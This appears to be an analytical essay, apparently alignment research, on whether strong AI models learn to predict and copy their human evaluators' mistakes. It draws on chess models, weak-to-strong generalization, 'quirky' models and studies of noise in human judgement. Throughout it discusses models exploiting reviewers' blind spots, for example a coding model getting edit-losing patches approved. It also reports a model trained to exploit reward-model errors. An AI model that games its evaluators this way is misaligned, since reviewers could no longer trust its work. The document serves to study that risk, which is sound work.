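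They listed 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, that a program can check on any board. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every setting, with a typical variation of about half a percentage point. If the low setting worked by stopping the network from detecting threats, the probes should have been less accurate there.

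Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in the retraining. The network therefore already had most of the information needed to choose the good move when it predicted a bad one.

This is the closest experimental counterpart to Yudkowsky's actress, who can play someone less able than herself, but the evidence has limits. A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Retraining on correct moves may also have taught the last layer something new. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 gets right at its highest settings, so the knowledge had to be somewhere in the network. And Maia-2 is no stronger than the better players it imitates. Still, nothing in the results suggests that knowledge of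 a threat interferes with predicting that someone will overlook it.

In Maia-3 the rating is a position on a line between two learned vectors, one for the weakest imaginable play and one for the strongest:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

For a player rated k = 1200, the mixture is 76% weak and 24% strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) emphasises that changing the mixture reorganises the network's computation without changing any weights. A single adjustable quantity can thus cover much of the difference between a beginner and an expert, provided the network has trained on both.

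### The curse of knowledge

People are worse at predicting weaker performers than Maia-2 appears to be. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber, 1989) tested an assumption then common among economists, that a better-informed person can reproduce the judgement of a less-informed one. The argument that a more capable model can fully simulate a weaker human evaluator relies on nearly the same assumption.

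One group of participants received financial information about real companies and forecast their earnings for a year that had already passed. A second group received the same information plus the actual earnings, and was paid more for estimating the first group's forecasts accurately. The forecasters had never seen the actual earnings, but the informed group couldn't ignore them, and its estimates were biased towards the true figures. When informed participants traded assets that paid out according to the first group's forecasts, competition between traders removed about half of the bias.

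Because of the curse of knowledge, someone who knows the answer overestimates how many others will find it. A coding model with the same bias would overestimate how often the reviewer notices lost edits, and would therefore pass up opportunities to exploit her. If strong models do have this bias, it makes their evaluators somewhat safer.

### Simulated people who know too much

Language models often show something that looks like the curse of knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models play the participants in well-known psychology experiments. In several of the experiments, the simulated participants behaved much as people had. In another, participants had to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's guesses vary widely, but the participants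 simulated by some of the more advanced models, including GPT-4, tended to give the exact figure. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

Ryan Liu and colleagues found a similar distortion in choices between gambles, in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people take the $45. The answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time followed the average more closely than people's choices do, both when a model played the person and when it predicted the person's choice. Liu and colleagues also compared what models and people infer from someone else's choices. These inferences agreed well, because people overestimate each other's rationality too. A model that learns about people from text learns partly from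 their beliefs about each other, which overstate how rational they are.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six models' answers to 750 reading questions with those of 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren. The researchers told the models to answer as a typical pupil of ten or eleven who might make mistakes. The children got about 69% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The models' scores were bunched so tightly at the top that random guessing gave a distribution closer to the children's.

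A model that outscores the children it is simulating may still be predicting their answers well. Suppose 69% of children answer each question correctly. The right answer is then always the most likely one from a typical child, so a model that always gives the most likely answer will score 100%. It will have predicted each answer as well as anyone could without knowing the child, but it will not have reproduced the spread of the children's answers. A fairer test of its understanding would be to ask what share of children will get each question right and check whether it identifies the hard ones. Balog and Bakken's remedy was to limit how many statements from the text the model may use when it answers, which brought the scores considerably closer to the children's.

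Simulating a misconception is a harder test because the model has to be wrong in a specific way and stay wrong. Developers use simulated pupils to train teachers and test tutoring software. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) gave seven models a misconception to hold and then corrected them. Real pupils often cling to a misconception, but the models tended to drop it after any correction and work out the right answer. In its survey of the field, *StudentSim* (2026) adds that simulated students differ from real ones in the kinds of errors they make as well as in how many problems they solve.

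Maia-2 suggests that a capable model doesn't have to forget what it knows to predict weaker players, since it represents the threat and predicts the blunder anyway. A common explanation for why chatbots do worse is that a capable model can't "unknow" what it has learned. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox and argues that a model told to act as a novice still reasons along lines shaped by expert knowledge. Training more likely explains the difference. Maia-2's loss went up whenever it predicted a better move than a weak player made. Chatbots' later training mostly rewards correct and helpful answers, and they are then told to do the opposite in a short instruction.

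Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found evidence that models often recognise what a character can't know but use it anyway when playing that character. He wrote 480 scenes in which a character can't hear or can't understand something another person says. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so that he could subtract lucky guesses. In 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they couldn't hear at 72 points above it. Yet most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive when Zhang asked. Characters stopped using the hidden facts when he gave the model only what the character had observed.

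That remedy wouldn't help a model predict the code reviewer, because the code that loses edits is already on her screen and she doesn't notice the problem.

### Whether newer and larger models do better

The studies have mixed results. Among the models Balog and Bakken tested, the more capable ones had scores further from the children's. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%, while the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.2%. Aher and colleagues also found their distortion in more advanced models.

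By contrast, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, found that more capable models generally slipped out of character less often when simulating pupils. They began with 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils in which the pupil had slipped at least once, most often by showing knowledge it wasn't supposed to have. They then replayed the teacher's question from many of these slips to five model configurations to see whether they repeated the slip. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. In conversation, GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

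Most models did worse when given the conversation so far. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original slips, repeated 61.7% of those in a subtraction exercise when given only the teacher's question, and 90.0% when its instructions included the conversation. Xu and colleagues chose cases in which a model had already failed, so these percentages don't show how often simulated pupils slip in general.

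Zhang also found that some stronger systems did well. Five of the six proprietary models he tested rarely leaked. But he raised leakage in two of those five to 13 and 21 percentage points by changing the layout of the scene and the description of the character, so their success depended partly on format.

These findings may differ because of how much each study told the model. Xu and Zhang spelled out what the simulated person doesn't know, and better models are better at following instructions. Balog and Bakken described only a typical ten-year-old and left the model to supply the limits, and greater capability didn't help. There are too few studies to be confident in this explanation. If it is right, it matters for simulating evaluators, because nobody writes down a reviewer's blind spots for the model. The model would have to learn them from her verdicts, as Maia learned from moves.

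### What only a human life teaches

The cognitive scientist Robert French had a more basic objection. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he argued that some human judgements rest on associations that only a human life can produce. The Turing test asks whether an interrogator with typed questions can tell a machine from a person. French's interrogator would ask each candidate to rate invented names, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. People have never considered these questions, but their answers show a pattern because the sounds recall words and experiences that most of them share. The interrogator would survey people beforehand and look for the candidate whose ratings differ from theirs.

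French thought a machine without a human body and upbringing would fail. He didn't believe anyone could program in the associations, because there are far too many of them and people can't list their own.

Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that nobody has to list these associations, because people leave traces of them in what they write. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appear near each other, and got reasonable answers to a sample of French's questions. Current language models train on far more text and learn far more from it than word counts, which favors Turney's side of the argument on this point.

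Text doesn't record everything, though. In another of French's examples, people recognise a word slightly faster after a related one, such as "butter" after "bread". The interrogator could measure those delays, but they leave no trace in writing. Few reviewers, similarly, write down that they skim the middle of a long function or relax after seeing a tidy comment, and many wouldn't know that they do.

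But a model can predict an evaluator's approval without knowing its cause. If she skims long functions and keeps approving patches with a flaw in the middle, a model can learn that pattern from her verdicts. French's objection is therefore strongest against a model that must predict an evaluator from reading alone, and it weakens as the model gets more of her verdicts to learn from. His test also compares averages over many people, while a model that simulates named survey respondents must tell one person from another.

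### Giving a verdict and predicting one

Much of the evidence that might seem to bear on simulation measures a model's own judgment instead. Developers now often use language models as judges, asking a model which of two answers is better and then checking whether people agree. The results don't show what the model would say if asked which answer people will prefer.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve such judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The best judge agreed with people 68.8% of the time. A rule that always gives the most common label agreed 66.0% of the time, because people often called the two answers equally good. The judge did much better than the rule on a measure that weights all labels equally. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did.

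A model may prefer the longer answer and still be able to work out that most people will choose the shorter one, so its disagreement with people doesn't show that it can't predict them. Close agreement wouldn't show that it can, since the model might share their standards or their mistakes. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) note in *EuroExec* that how well AI judges represent experts is still an open question.

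The difference between judging work well and predicting an evaluator's judgment matters most where the evaluator has a blind spot. Suppose a model's own verdict matches the evaluator's on 80 code patches out of 100. The other 20 all have a bug that loses users' edits, and she approves them although the model would reject them. If the model reports its own verdict as its prediction of hers, it will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every patch on which it could have exploited her blind spot. Cases where the two verdicts differ are therefore the informative ones, and experiments that train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels come closer to testing them.

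McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also scored predictions separately by the quality of the person's move, in chess. They used Stockfish's evaluation to decide which move was best, so the same Stockfish setup could never have matched a blunder in that test. Maia's match rate also fell as the moves got worse, but it stayed above Leela's at almost every level of move quality, including on the largest errors.

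## Whether training teaches a strong model its supervisor's mistakes

Maia learned people's chess mistakes because its developers wanted it to predict people. Developers who train a model on an evaluator's verdicts usually want something else, such as working code or true answers, and treat the verdicts as evidence of which outputs qualify. When some verdicts are wrong, the model might learn the mistakes along with the task, or only the task. If training supplies enough data and pressure to learn how the evaluator judges, as the fourth premise claims, then the model should learn at least her regular mistakes.

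### A weaker model in the evaluator's place

In 2023 no general-purpose model was far enough beyond human evaluators to test this directly, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small language model supervise a large one in the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the small model on correct answers to half of a set of questions, then had it answer the other half. They trained the large model, called the student, on those answers, including the mistakes, and never showed it the correct ones. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with good supervision.

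They scored each student by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the copy that trained on correct answers. In one of their smaller experiments the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, which labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The better of two students reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42%. A student that copied its supervisor on every photograph would have the same accuracy as the supervisor and recover nothing.

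The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model's initial training used about ten million times as much computing as the smallest's. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisor, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10%.

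The strong student models outperformed their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels. This surprising result is evidence against the idea that training on flawed labels simply makes a strong model a copy of its supervisor.

The reward-model result suggests that a capable model may not predict people well without much help. The correct labels in that task were people's choices between two answers, and the supervisor's labels were a small model's predictions of those choices. Although a large model's training data includes a great deal about what people like, after training on the supervisor's labels it predicted people's choices only slightly better than the supervisor did. It did much better when trained on the real choices. First training the large model on the text of the answers, without any information about which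 ones people preferred, raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### How much of the supervisor the students copied

Burns and colleagues also measured how often a student and its supervisor gave the same answer to new questions. The rate was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

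Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student agrees with it on 80. At least ten of their shared answers must be wrong, because the supervisor got only 70 right. If they share 66 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, the student disagrees with the supervisor's other 16 wrong answers. Each question has only two possible answers, so the student gets those 16 right, for a total of 66 + 16 = 82. In this invented example, the student beats its supervisor by 12 points while repeating almost half of its mistakes.

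Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and the trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. If greater capability made a model better at simulating its supervisor, we would expect larger students to agree more. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones, at least when they have little training data. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks are surprisingly bad at reproducing each other's predictions, even with ample capacity.

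The student learned more of its supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true task often rose at first, then fell well before it had gone through the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would need correct answers to find the best moment. With unlimited data and training, a student trained only to fit its supervisor's labels should end up copying the supervisor perfectly.

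Burns and colleagues, however, reduced the copying by changing what training rewards. They added a second target, the student's own answer rounded to a firm yes or no, and gave it up to 75% of the weight in the largest students. A student confident that the supervisor was wrong could then keep its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student repeated fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student fit the truth better than it fit the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

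Disagreeing with a supervisor isn't always an improvement. In chess, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but they recovered less of the gap, and some did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's mistake and make a different one.

### When disagreement measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Their result covers tasks in which the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference. They call the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor's labels the misfit. Then

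student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Suppose two patches do the same thing and both deserve a 6, but only one has tidy comments. The supervisor gives the tidy patch a 9 and the bare one a 5, so its average squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5. A student that reads only the working code has to give both patches the same score, and the best fit to 9 and 5 is 7. That score is 2 points from the supervisor's on each patch, so the average squared misfit is 4. It is 1 point from the correct score on each, so the student's average squared error is 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit (5 − 4).

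The student did not learn the supervisor's preference for comments because it had no way to express that preference, but it learned the supervisor's general leniency, the extra point that both patches receive on average.

The proof is geometric and treats every rule the student could learn as a point in a region. Charikar and colleagues assume that the true rule is in the region and that the region is convex, meaning that a blend of any two rules in it is also in it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. A step from there towards the true rule stays inside the region, so it can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the true rule must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

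In simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The match was rougher in tests on real molecules, where a strong network learned to predict properties such as solubility from weaker networks' labels. On one of those datasets, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by about 0.04 to 0.17. Some excess is expected when the student can represent the true rule only approximately or the data are limited. When Charikar and colleagues had the weaker network learn from the stronger one instead, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

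The theorem is less reassuring when the student is very capable. If the student in the example could read comments, it could match the supervisor's 9 and 5 exactly, so the misfit would be zero, the error would be 5 and the guaranteed gain would be gone. The first student was protected by a limit on what it could represent, and a model that understands how people react to tidy comments doesn't have that limit. Something else would have to keep it from fitting the labels so closely, such as too little data or a penalty during training.

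### What later work added

Much of the theory since then concerns what might stop a student from learning its supervisor's errors. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the result to classification, where a model chooses between categories, using a different measure of disagreement. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the requirement that the student's region be convex. They found that a student is more likely to improve when it learns something close to the teacher's average prediction, and that making the student larger can help it do so. This fits the idea that random errors cancel out during training, but averaging does not remove an error the teacher makes every time.

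*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups, based on the student's advantage: greater capacity than its teacher, stronger or different regularisation that discourages it from fitting the labels too closely, or training that stops before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. It looks for a mechanism that could operate without any of these advantages. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns that excessive training makes a strong model overfit weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cautions that many earlier frameworks are abstract and don't show that ordinary training would produce the gains they describe.

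Developers also meet this problem in practice when they train a strong model to write better text. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training a strong student directly on a weaker model's behaviour limits it to the weaker model's level and damages its existing abilities. The paper's method instead trains the student on the difference between a model that is better at the task and one that is worse, so that the student learns the direction of improvement without imitating either model.

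A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that filter out some of their supervisors' errors but learn others. Only the errors a student learns do harm, so which supervisor is best depends on the student.

### Mistakes that are easy to learn

Burns and colleagues had already tested this by controlling the kind of mistakes the supervisor made. In one experiment, they built a supervisor that used only some of the many features a language model had computed from science questions. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly if it learned to ignore the features the supervisor didn't use. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

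They then replaced those labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the original accuracy. The student could not predict which labels would be wrong, and it became far more accurate than the labels it trained on. When they added random flips to the limited supervisor's labels, the student performed about as well as that supervisor had without the flips. It had filtered out the noise and kept the systematic mistakes. A model trained on thousands of a reviewer's scores could likewise filter out the effect of her being tired on Fridays but still learn to approve patches that lose edits, as she does.

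A systematic mistake is easiest to learn when a simple feature predicts it. In another test, Burns and colleagues put the wrong labels on the longest questions, with the same number of errors as the small-model supervisor made. The students learned these mistakes much faster. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, each question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. The student could then copy the supervisor without understanding it, and the average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the extra target that rewards confidence, it was under 5%, compared with about 80% on the original questions. The students still had the knowledge to do better, but copying was easier to learn.

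### Mistakes tied to a name

The student in these experiments has only one supervisor, and nothing in its training rewards it for distinguishing that supervisor's opinions from the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, gave models two labellers, Alice and Bob. Training rewarded the correct answer when a question included Alice's name and Bob's answer when it included his. Bob made systematic errors. They trained eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

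Bob's rules resemble shortcuts a careless person might take. Mallen and colleagues had him call a review positive if it contained any of 2,000 positive words, and say that one sentence contradicted another if the second contained a word such as "not" or "never". On addition problems, he accepted a result whose first digit was one too high. For most question sets, the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob.

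The models learned to give Bob's wrong answers while still representing something close to the right ones, which is roughly what a model would have to do to knowingly exploit an evaluator's blind spot. The researchers trained probes to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that followed Alice's answers to her own hard questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also tries to elicit latent knowledge, but trains a second persona inside the model instead of an outside probe.

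Two of Bob's habits were hard to teach. In one set of questions, he took the largest city in a region to be its capital. Since the largest city often is the capital, this rule may have differed from the truth too rarely for the models to learn it well. In the other set, he accepted anyone with the right first name as the author of a book. A model can imitate this only if it has learned who wrote the book, and even on Alice's hard questions the probes scored only 0.64. A more knowledgeable model would probably have learned this mistake more easily, so greater ability can help a model imitate someone who is wrong.

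Bob's name made the two ways of judging easy to separate, but other signs of who is judging could also separate them. Mallen and colleagues imagine a model that trains on code of mixed quality and learns to write security flaws when a prompt resembles the worse code. A model that trains on several reviewers' scores might likewise distinguish the reviewers by project or by the style of their requests. Without such signs, it would have to fit one set of habits to all of them, and mistakes that only one reviewer regularly made would look much like noise.

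### Mistakes described in documents

A model can also learn about an evaluator's errors without seeing the verdicts that contain them. In a 2025 study of ways to audit models, Anthropic gave a model documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it must have learned about from the descriptions.

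This goes further than the experiments with Bob, in which models learned each mistake from examples. If a coding model has read warnings that reviewers overlook lost edits, it could act on them before any reviewer has scored its work. But training on 47 of the errors gave Anthropic's model a lot of practice in looking for the grader's mistakes, and the documents explicitly described the other five. Inferring an unrecorded blind spot from a reviewer's scores is much harder.

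### Rare mistakes and human supervisors

Most of the mistakes in these experiments were common. AlexNet mislabelled 43% of the photographs, and Bob followed his rule whenever his name appeared. A real blind spot may come up far less often. If one patch in a thousand can lose an edit, then 10,000 scored patches contain about ten, and the reviewer may reject some of those for unrelated reasons. Christiano and colleagues argued that even a few such mistakes favour a human simulator, but Burns and colleagues' student models took time to learn even frequent ones. A handful of examples might have little effect unless the model already predicted that sort of oversight.

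Training might well teach a strong model its supervisor's mistakes if the supervisor is human. Burns and colleagues call this possibility a major weakness of using small models as supervisors. Their students had no particular reason to know what mistakes a small model makes, whereas language models train on vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people think and say. Large students' difficulty in copying small models is therefore weak evidence about whether they would struggle to copy people. The test that printed the supervisor's answer in the question may be a better guide to how a model behaves when it already understands its evaluator.

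The students' initial training also probably included good human answers to similar questions, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. A model beyond human level might lack that advantage. In the photograph experiment, the student had never trained on labelled images before AlexNet supervised it, and it still recovered about 42% of the gap. This is some evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen better answers first, though AlexNet's mistakes are no more like a human's than a small language model's are.

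Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used computing students as evaluators, is closer to this than any experiment with a model supervisor, although its training used a simple rule in place of the students. The model in that experiment learned to produce work for an evaluator rather than judge work on the evaluator's behalf, so it could get faulty programs approved without having to state that they were correct.

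## Inconsistent verdicts and the limit they set on prediction

A model learning to write working code loses little by ignoring an evaluator's random mistakes, but each of those mistakes can make a prediction wrong when a model is trying to predict her verdicts. If she would give the same patch a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday, the model can't determine from the patch which score she will give.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes unwanted variation in professional judgement, including occasion noise. A review in strategy+business, *How noisy is your company*, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Stable differences between evaluators are distinct from occasion noise because a model could learn them.

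### The same item, judged twice

To measure occasion noise, researchers need people to judge the same thing twice without recognising it the second time. People will look more consistent than they are if they remember their first answer, and less consistent if they have learned something in between.

Grimstad and Jørgensen dealt with the memory problem in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* by hiding six repeated tasks among sixty. Seven experienced software consultants estimated how many hours each task would take them, in three sessions about a month apart. When a consultant estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate was on average 71% above the lower, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.7. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30 hours for the same task. Every consultant had at least one repeated task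 for which one estimate was at least double the other.

Collins cites a similar case from medicine, a 1974 study by Einhorn in which pathologists rated the severity of disease in the same biopsies twice. Their second ratings correlated at 0.63 with their first.

Fingerprint examiners are much more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", and examiners almost always repeated their decisions on some pairs of prints but rarely did on others. Wine judges also seem to be most consistent on clear cases. According to econlife's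 *noisy decisions from baseball umpires and wine judges* (2021), they were perfectly consistent only about 18% of the time, mostly on wines they disliked.

The fingerprint retest also separates chance mistakes from blind spots. In their first test, the examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of the same-finger comparisons, and they repeated 30% of those errors when they saw the same pairs again. That is well above 8.8%, so some pairs reliably mislead examiners, but most of the errors didn't recur. The examiners had also wrongly declared four matches, and they repeated none of those errors.

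There is less evidence about how consistently people judge the output of AI models, and the results vary a lot with the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer used stored information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

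Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were steadier when they judged how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) covers spoken descriptions of on-screen events, some written by people and some by AI. It measures consistency with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Italian annotator scored 0.72 on overall quality and the German annotator 0.80, but consistency in marking one type of fault, a gap in context, was only 0.04. A person can therefore judge overall quality quite consistently while being very inconsistent in identifying faults.

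In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argues that comparisons are less noisy than scores because people needn't agree on what a "four" means. That would favour the paired choices that developers often use to train reward models. But using comparisons mainly removes disagreement between people, and one person's comparisons can also be noisy, as the 68.0% above shows.

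### The noise ceiling

The invented shares from earlier give a simple way to calculate how much noise limits prediction. The shared part accounted for 0.5 of the variance in a reviewer's scores, her personal part for 0.3 and occasion noise for 0.2. The first two together are the average score she would give a patch over many occasions, so

score = her average for the patch + occasion noise,

with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. If she scores the same patches twice, the averages stay the same and the noise is new each time. The correlation between her two sets of scores is the variance they have in common divided by the total variance:

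0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

A model can't follow the noise, so the best it can do is predict her average for every patch. The correlation between those averages and a single set of her scores is

0.8 / (√0.8 × √1) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

This is the noise ceiling, the best result any predictor could reach given her inconsistency. It is higher than 0.8 because a perfect model's predictions contain no noise, while a comparison between two of her own scores has noise on both sides. Such a model would therefore predict her next score better than her last score does. By the same calculation, the ceiling would be about 0.84 for the software consultants and 0.79 for the pathologists.

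The ceiling is higher if the model predicts an average of several scores. If the reviewer scores each patch on four separate occasions, the noise in the average has a variance of 0.05, and the ceiling rises to √(0.8 / 0.85), or about 0.97.

### Self-agreement is not the limit on accuracy

It is tempting to assume that nobody can predict a person more accurately than she agrees with herself. For verdicts of approval or refusal, this is false. Suppose a reviewer approves a patch with probability 0.9 whenever she sees it. Her verdicts on two occasions match if she approves both times or refuses both times, which happens

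0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

of the time. A model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time.

Her rate of self-agreement, s, is a lower limit on the best accuracy a model can reach if it knows all her probabilities. The upper limit is (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2. The best accuracy equals the lower limit if she is certain about some patches and evenly split on the rest. It equals the upper limit if she is equally unsure about all of them, as in the example, where s = 0.82 gives 90%.

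The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted people's clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, and the people who returned repeated 73.9% of their clear preferences. The model may still have a good deal of room to improve, because self-agreement of 73.9% allows an accuracy of up to about 85%. This limit is rough, since the self-agreement figure rests on ten people and 46 comparisons and counts a change from a preference to a tie as disagreement.

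Researchers often use self-agreement as a benchmark for "digital twins", language models that predict a person's new answers from earlier ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the self-agreement benchmark. By this measure, the model that always predicts approval would score 0.90 / 0.82, or 110%, even though it can't tell one patch from another.

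Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) proposed a better yardstick in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets out the formula, it compares the model's error with that of a simple baseline and with the lowest error that any predictor could achieve:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

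With the shares above, a baseline that predicts the reviewer's average score for every patch has an average squared error of 1. The lowest achievable error is 0.2, the variance of her noise. A model with an error of 0.4 explains 60% of the variance in her scores, but its completeness is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. If the baseline instead always predicts approval, a model that does the same has a completeness of zero.

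The lowest achievable error is hard to know in practice. Fudenberg and colleagues used machine learning to estimate it for how people value lotteries, play an unfamiliar game, and make up sequences meant to look random. Established theories varied widely in completeness. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that several economic models, including models of how much guaranteed money people would accept in place of a lottery, are nearly complete even though such models usually predict far from perfectly. Low accuracy may therefore mean that a model misses much of what is predictable in people's behaviour, or that it already captures nearly all of it.

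### When the copy outperforms the judge

A model of a person's judgments that leaves out her inconsistency can judge more accurately than she does. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg examined the verdicts of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to match that psychologist's verdicts as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' verdicts correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas' results correlated 0.31.

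Unlike the formula, a psychologist may weigh the same test scores differently on different days. If the reviewer's average scores correlate at 0.50 with the true quality of patches, noise reduces the correlation for her individual scores to 0.50 × 0.89, or about 0.45. The scores of a model that reproduced her averages would correlate at 0.50.

Robyn Dawes found the same effect in university admissions, and Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of 86 articles found that replacing judges with models of them usually helps. But in a review of fifteen studies mentioned by Grimstad and Jørgensen, experts estimating software effort generally did no worse than models, possibly because the models relied on expert judgement for their inputs.

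Dawes and Corrigan reported in 1974 that formulas with random weights did about as well as those modeled on the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. In Goldberg's data, the random-weight formulas had a correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses. Consistency accounted for much of the formulas' success, and the judge's particular way of weighing the evidence seems to have added little. That success therefore doesn't show that the formulas captured how each judge thinks.

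A model that copied the reviewer's averages would keep her blind spots, though. It would overrate patches that lose edits, and would do so more consistently than she does.

### What a model needs for approval

Random variation in a reviewer's verdicts keeps a model from reliably simulating her exactly. If she approves each of 100 patches independently with probability 0.9, the best prediction is that she will approve all of them. The chance that all 100 predictions are right is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, however capable the model is.

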